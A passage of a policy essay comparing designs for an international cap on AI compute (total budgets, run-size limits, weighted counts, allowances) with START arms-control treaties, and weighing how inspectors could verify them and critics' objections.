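A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, and 10^26.8 ≈ 6 × 10²⁶). That is far above the threshold for the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, although the model's training run would not exceed that threshold.

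This substitution requires extra compute every time the model is used. Suppose a country has a yearly budget of 10²⁷ FLOP and a run limit of 10²⁴, and an ordinary answer takes 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. An answer that uses 10,000 times as much compute takes 8 × 10¹⁸. After training one model at the limit, the country could produce about 125 million of these answers a year, compared with more than a trillion ordinary ones. That would be too few for a mass-market service, but it could support a large programme of weapons or AI research.

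Ord cautions that extra inference helps most with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. He adds that many techniques stop improving beyond some point, however much compute they use, though developers have been pushing that point back quickly. For example, OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

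*Beyond Training* (2026) concludes from this kind of evidence that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. It treats training thresholds as a useful but insufficient first screen and calls for separate rules on inference. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. The small model keeps much of the large one's ability, but its own training run may look harmless.

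Falling compute requirements also blur the categories. If the compute needed for a given capability continues to fall by two-thirds a year, a compute budget that covers one run at that level today will cover three next year and a thousand in a little over six years. By then, a run that counts as small will produce capabilities that only a large run can produce now. The warheads and missiles that START I counted did not change in this way.

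Substitution is a reason to limit total compute, because a party that replaces training with inference still draws on the same budget. But the budget would have to be very tight to stop the programme of 125 million answers, and a budget that tight would shut down ordinary services first. Substitution also counts against narrow sublimits, which a party could meet by doing the same work under another heading. It weakens a limit on run size, but such a limit still has some use because a larger run gives a better model, to which a party can then apply extra inference.

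### What inspectors would have to see

Under New START, freedom to mix made inspection harder, because inspectors had to count the warheads on individual missiles. A compute budget with no sublimits would make inspection easier, because inspectors would need to know only how much computation the chips had done, regardless of its purpose.

| Limit | What inspectors must establish | How a party might cheat |
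|---|---|---|
| Total number of chips | How many chips each country has | Hiding or smuggling chips |
| Yearly compute budget | How hard the chips worked | Falsifying meters or records |
| Size of each run | Which chips worked on the same model, and for how long | Declaring one run as several |
| Share for inference | Whether chips were training models or running them | Using inference to make training data |
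| Share for safety research | What the research was for | Describing other research as safety work |

The top of the table is not easy to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but public sources revealed the facility locations for only 15 per cent of the chips. Governments have more powerful methods, and a treaty would require declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access to data centres.

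*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses are accurate, that operators have accounted for all the compute at known sites, and that no party has hidden sites. Sublimits add work to checking declared uses, because each new category is something else an operator could declare falsely. The search for hidden sites is much the same with or without them.

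Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. To check a budget, inspectors could use power readings to estimate how much work a site had done and compare this with what the operator had declared. To check a run limit, they would also need to know which chips were exchanging data, and to link work on the same model at different sites or in different months.

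Separating training from inference looks feasible. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data, and *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, reports experiments in which bandwidth limits distinguished the two. The method uses only information about the communication between chips, so inspectors would not have to read the data itself. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a more intrusive system that records network traffic, takes random samples and reruns them in a sealed facility. It could also check that a data centre ran only approved models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that inspectors can verify the amount of compute and its division between training and inference now or in the near future.

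No meter can show the purpose of a research project. Lifland and colleagues would address this by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that secretly used its safety allocation to improve its models would then have to share the improvement with its competitors. They admit that too much openness could make the research less useful, since companies would keep their best methods out of it. If rival governments adopted the same rule, publication might also reveal military secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to monitor research and acknowledges that work on the subject could also help people evade the restrictions.

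*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains why finer categories could make agreement harder even if the technology worked. A data centre may serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies at once. An inspector who learns enough to classify its work may also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its compute and which sites support its armed forces. Governments that fear this restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads opponents of the treaty to demand still more access. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

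Much of the equipment needed for any of these designs has yet to be built or tested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools, including meters inside chips, that do not yet exist in a form good enough for a treaty. Baker and colleagues expect that parties could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely heavily on people and simple counts, which favours designs near the top of the table.

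### One total and one limit on run size

The simplest compromise is a total cap with one sublimit, on the size of a training run. Each party might be allowed 10²⁸ FLOP a year but no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. It could then train up to a thousand models at the limit, or train one and use the other 99.9 per cent of its budget for inference. Negotiators would not have to define safety research or decide how much compute customers should get.

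*The Closing Window* (2026) gives a strong reason to choose this sublimit. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments also have to monitor inference, either by looking for forbidden tasks or by checking that chips run only approved models. Preventing the training of such a model would be far easier. A run limit set low enough could therefore make most of the other sublimits unnecessary. This would not hold if dangerous models already existed when the treaty began, or if extra inference could make permitted models dangerous.

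The treaty would still need to define a run. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, spend 5 × 10²⁴ having it write training material, and train a successor on that material with another 9 × 10²⁴. Each step would fall below a limit of 10²⁵. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that leads to the final system, which here comes to 2.3 × 10²⁵ and exceeds the limit. That rule would close the loophole, but inspectors would have to trace which earlier models contributed to each new one. The parties would also have to decide how to treat a model that anyone can download, since it may have been trained in another country or before the treaty.

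Ord considers a two-level threshold that would cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and models above 10²⁴ FLOP trained to benefit from large amounts of inference. This would catch some models that a single threshold misses, but Ord thinks it would be more complicated and leave fewer clear boundaries.

### Weights, shares and allowances

Another design would keep one total but count risky uses more heavily. START I and New START did the reverse for bombers, which they counted at less than their real load. If all training counted five times and inference once, a party with a budget of 10²⁸ could still carry out a single run of 2 × 10²⁷. To discourage large runs, the weight would have to rise with size. For example, a run of *C* FLOP above 10²⁴ might count as

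*C* × (*C* / 10²⁴).

| FLOP in each run | Counts as | Runs that fit in a budget of 10²⁸ | FLOP actually used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10,000 | 10²⁸ |
| 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 100 | 10²⁷ |
| 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ | 1 | 10²⁶ |

With this formula, a party could choose one run of 10²⁶, but only by giving up everything else. The largest possible run is the square root of the budget multiplied by 10²⁴, so a tenfold increase in the budget would raise it only about threefold. Parties could still choose their mix, but the same amount of compute would use more of the budget if concentrated in fewer, larger runs.

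The formula would also reward false declarations. A developer who reported a run of 10²⁶ as a hundred runs of 10²⁴ would reduce the count from 10²⁸ to 10²⁶. Nobody has measured the danger of each use well enough to justify a particular weight. American and Soviet negotiators agreed on what a bomber was, but their proposals for counting a B-52 ranged from six to 28 weapons. Parties to a compute cap would have to settle several disputed weights, instead of the one disputed number required for a run limit.

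Lifland and colleagues would require each company to devote minimum shares of its compute to certain uses, for example 70 per cent to outside customers and 25 per cent to published safety research. Companies could use the remaining 5 per cent to make models more capable. Out of a total of 10²⁸ FLOP, that is 5 × 10²⁶, enough for a single run 500 times the size at which the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would apply, and this allowance would grow with the total. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledge that fixed shares slow progress most while AI is less capable, although the danger is likely to be greatest later. They would prefer the government to limit risk directly, using estimates from outside assessors, but admit that this requires difficult judgments and gives governments more room for abuse.

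The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests letting companies choose their own mix until they cross a threshold. A government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed the threshold, it would give them incentives to move compute to inference, new applications or safety. This suits a technology whose risks are uncertain, but under a treaty both governments would have to agree that a company had crossed the threshold, probably at a tense moment.

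*AI 2040* sorts chips partly by how much inspectors can see. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, lists the proposed worldwide caps: 100,000 H100-equivalents for inference that keeps no record of users' data, 100 million for inference with a partial guarantee of privacy, and 100 billion for inference with none. START I similarly set a lower limit on mobile missiles, which were hard to verify, than on missiles in general. The review objects that under the plan governments could read almost everything people did with AI, and that it has no procedure for deciding which uses to permit. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan would still work with far more private inference.

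The United States has already written a rule, though not a treaty, that combined a ceiling with a sublimit. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped exports of chips to many countries and required large American cloud companies to keep at least half their compute at home. The sublimit applied to where compute was located, which is much easier to check than how it is used. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect.

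Tradable allowances would give parties the most freedom. Bornstein and Bedi propose a system for companies in which a regulator hands out compute allowances and firms that need less can sell the rest. The regulator could multiply each firm's past use by a fraction below one, a method called grandfathering, or reward firms that use less compute than a benchmark for the same output. Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete, so efficiency serves their aims. Under a safety treaty, a market that rewards developers for getting more from each FLOP would speed up the improvements that erode a fixed cap. Trading would be safest for inference compute, with the same run limit for everyone.

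Of these designs, a total cap with one limit on individual runs gives parties the most freedom while requiring the fewest definitions. It also resembles the one START I sublimit that would have been easy to keep in 2010, the limit on heavy missiles, which restricted the most concentrated weapons without restricting the rest of the force.

### Whether AI can be counted at all

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject every version of a compute cap. They call applying the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control to AI a category error, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapons. They argue that one model can write a legal brief, a fraudulent email and a protein design, which leaves an inspector nothing to count. They also argue that countries compete over chip time, trained models, engineers and electricity,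 and that "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings". According to their endnote, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas generated in a conversation with one of them.

The example of the versatile model is a good argument against sublimits on how people use finished models, but a much weaker one against a limit on training runs, which applies before the model exists and doesn't depend on its later uses. Baker and colleagues also confine their methods to thousands of chips working for months, so the methods wouldn't cover an ordinary user's legal brief or email. A plain compute budget doesn't require anyone to tell harmless uses from harmful ones, because it counts both. A treaty that allows more freedom to mix therefore depends less on the distinctions that Dodge and Hochberg think impossible.

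Their own policy also requires somebody to count chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, the tools to make them and cloud access to them. They expect these advantages to last five to ten years if governments enforce the controls well. The concentrated supply chain that helps governments enforce export controls would also help inspectors. But export controls can succeed while missing some chips, whereas a treaty partner would want to know about nearly all of them.

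Dodge and Hochberg give evidence that the present controls are leaky. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. The cloud cases also expose a gap in the idea of a national budget, because a treaty would have to specify whether a Chinese company's training run in a Malaysian data centre counted against China, Malaysia or the American owner of the chips.

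*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares chip tracking with the American rules on addictive medicines, which millions of people use legally. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and patients mostly do not notice. This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody can track a widely used product. But the American government would need China's consent to inspect Chinese data centres, which it does not need for pharmacies at home.

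Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found the general-purpose objection common among critics. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance, and that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful too. By that standard, two differences from the nuclear case are instructive: chips are easier to count than their uses, and they change uses far faster than missiles change warheads.

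Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos, which are easy to identify, and fermenters used in biotechnology, which can produce beer, vaccines or weapons. A large training run needs so many chips and so much power that inspectors could reasonably monitor it for now. Daley does not expect training compute to remain a good measure permanently, because inference can add new capabilities without another training run.

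None of these replies answers the political half of the objection. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat, and think it favours limits because it is behind. Daley proposes only advance warning of large runs, and assumes, without trying to prove it, that both governments would want such warning. A country that expected its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to agree.
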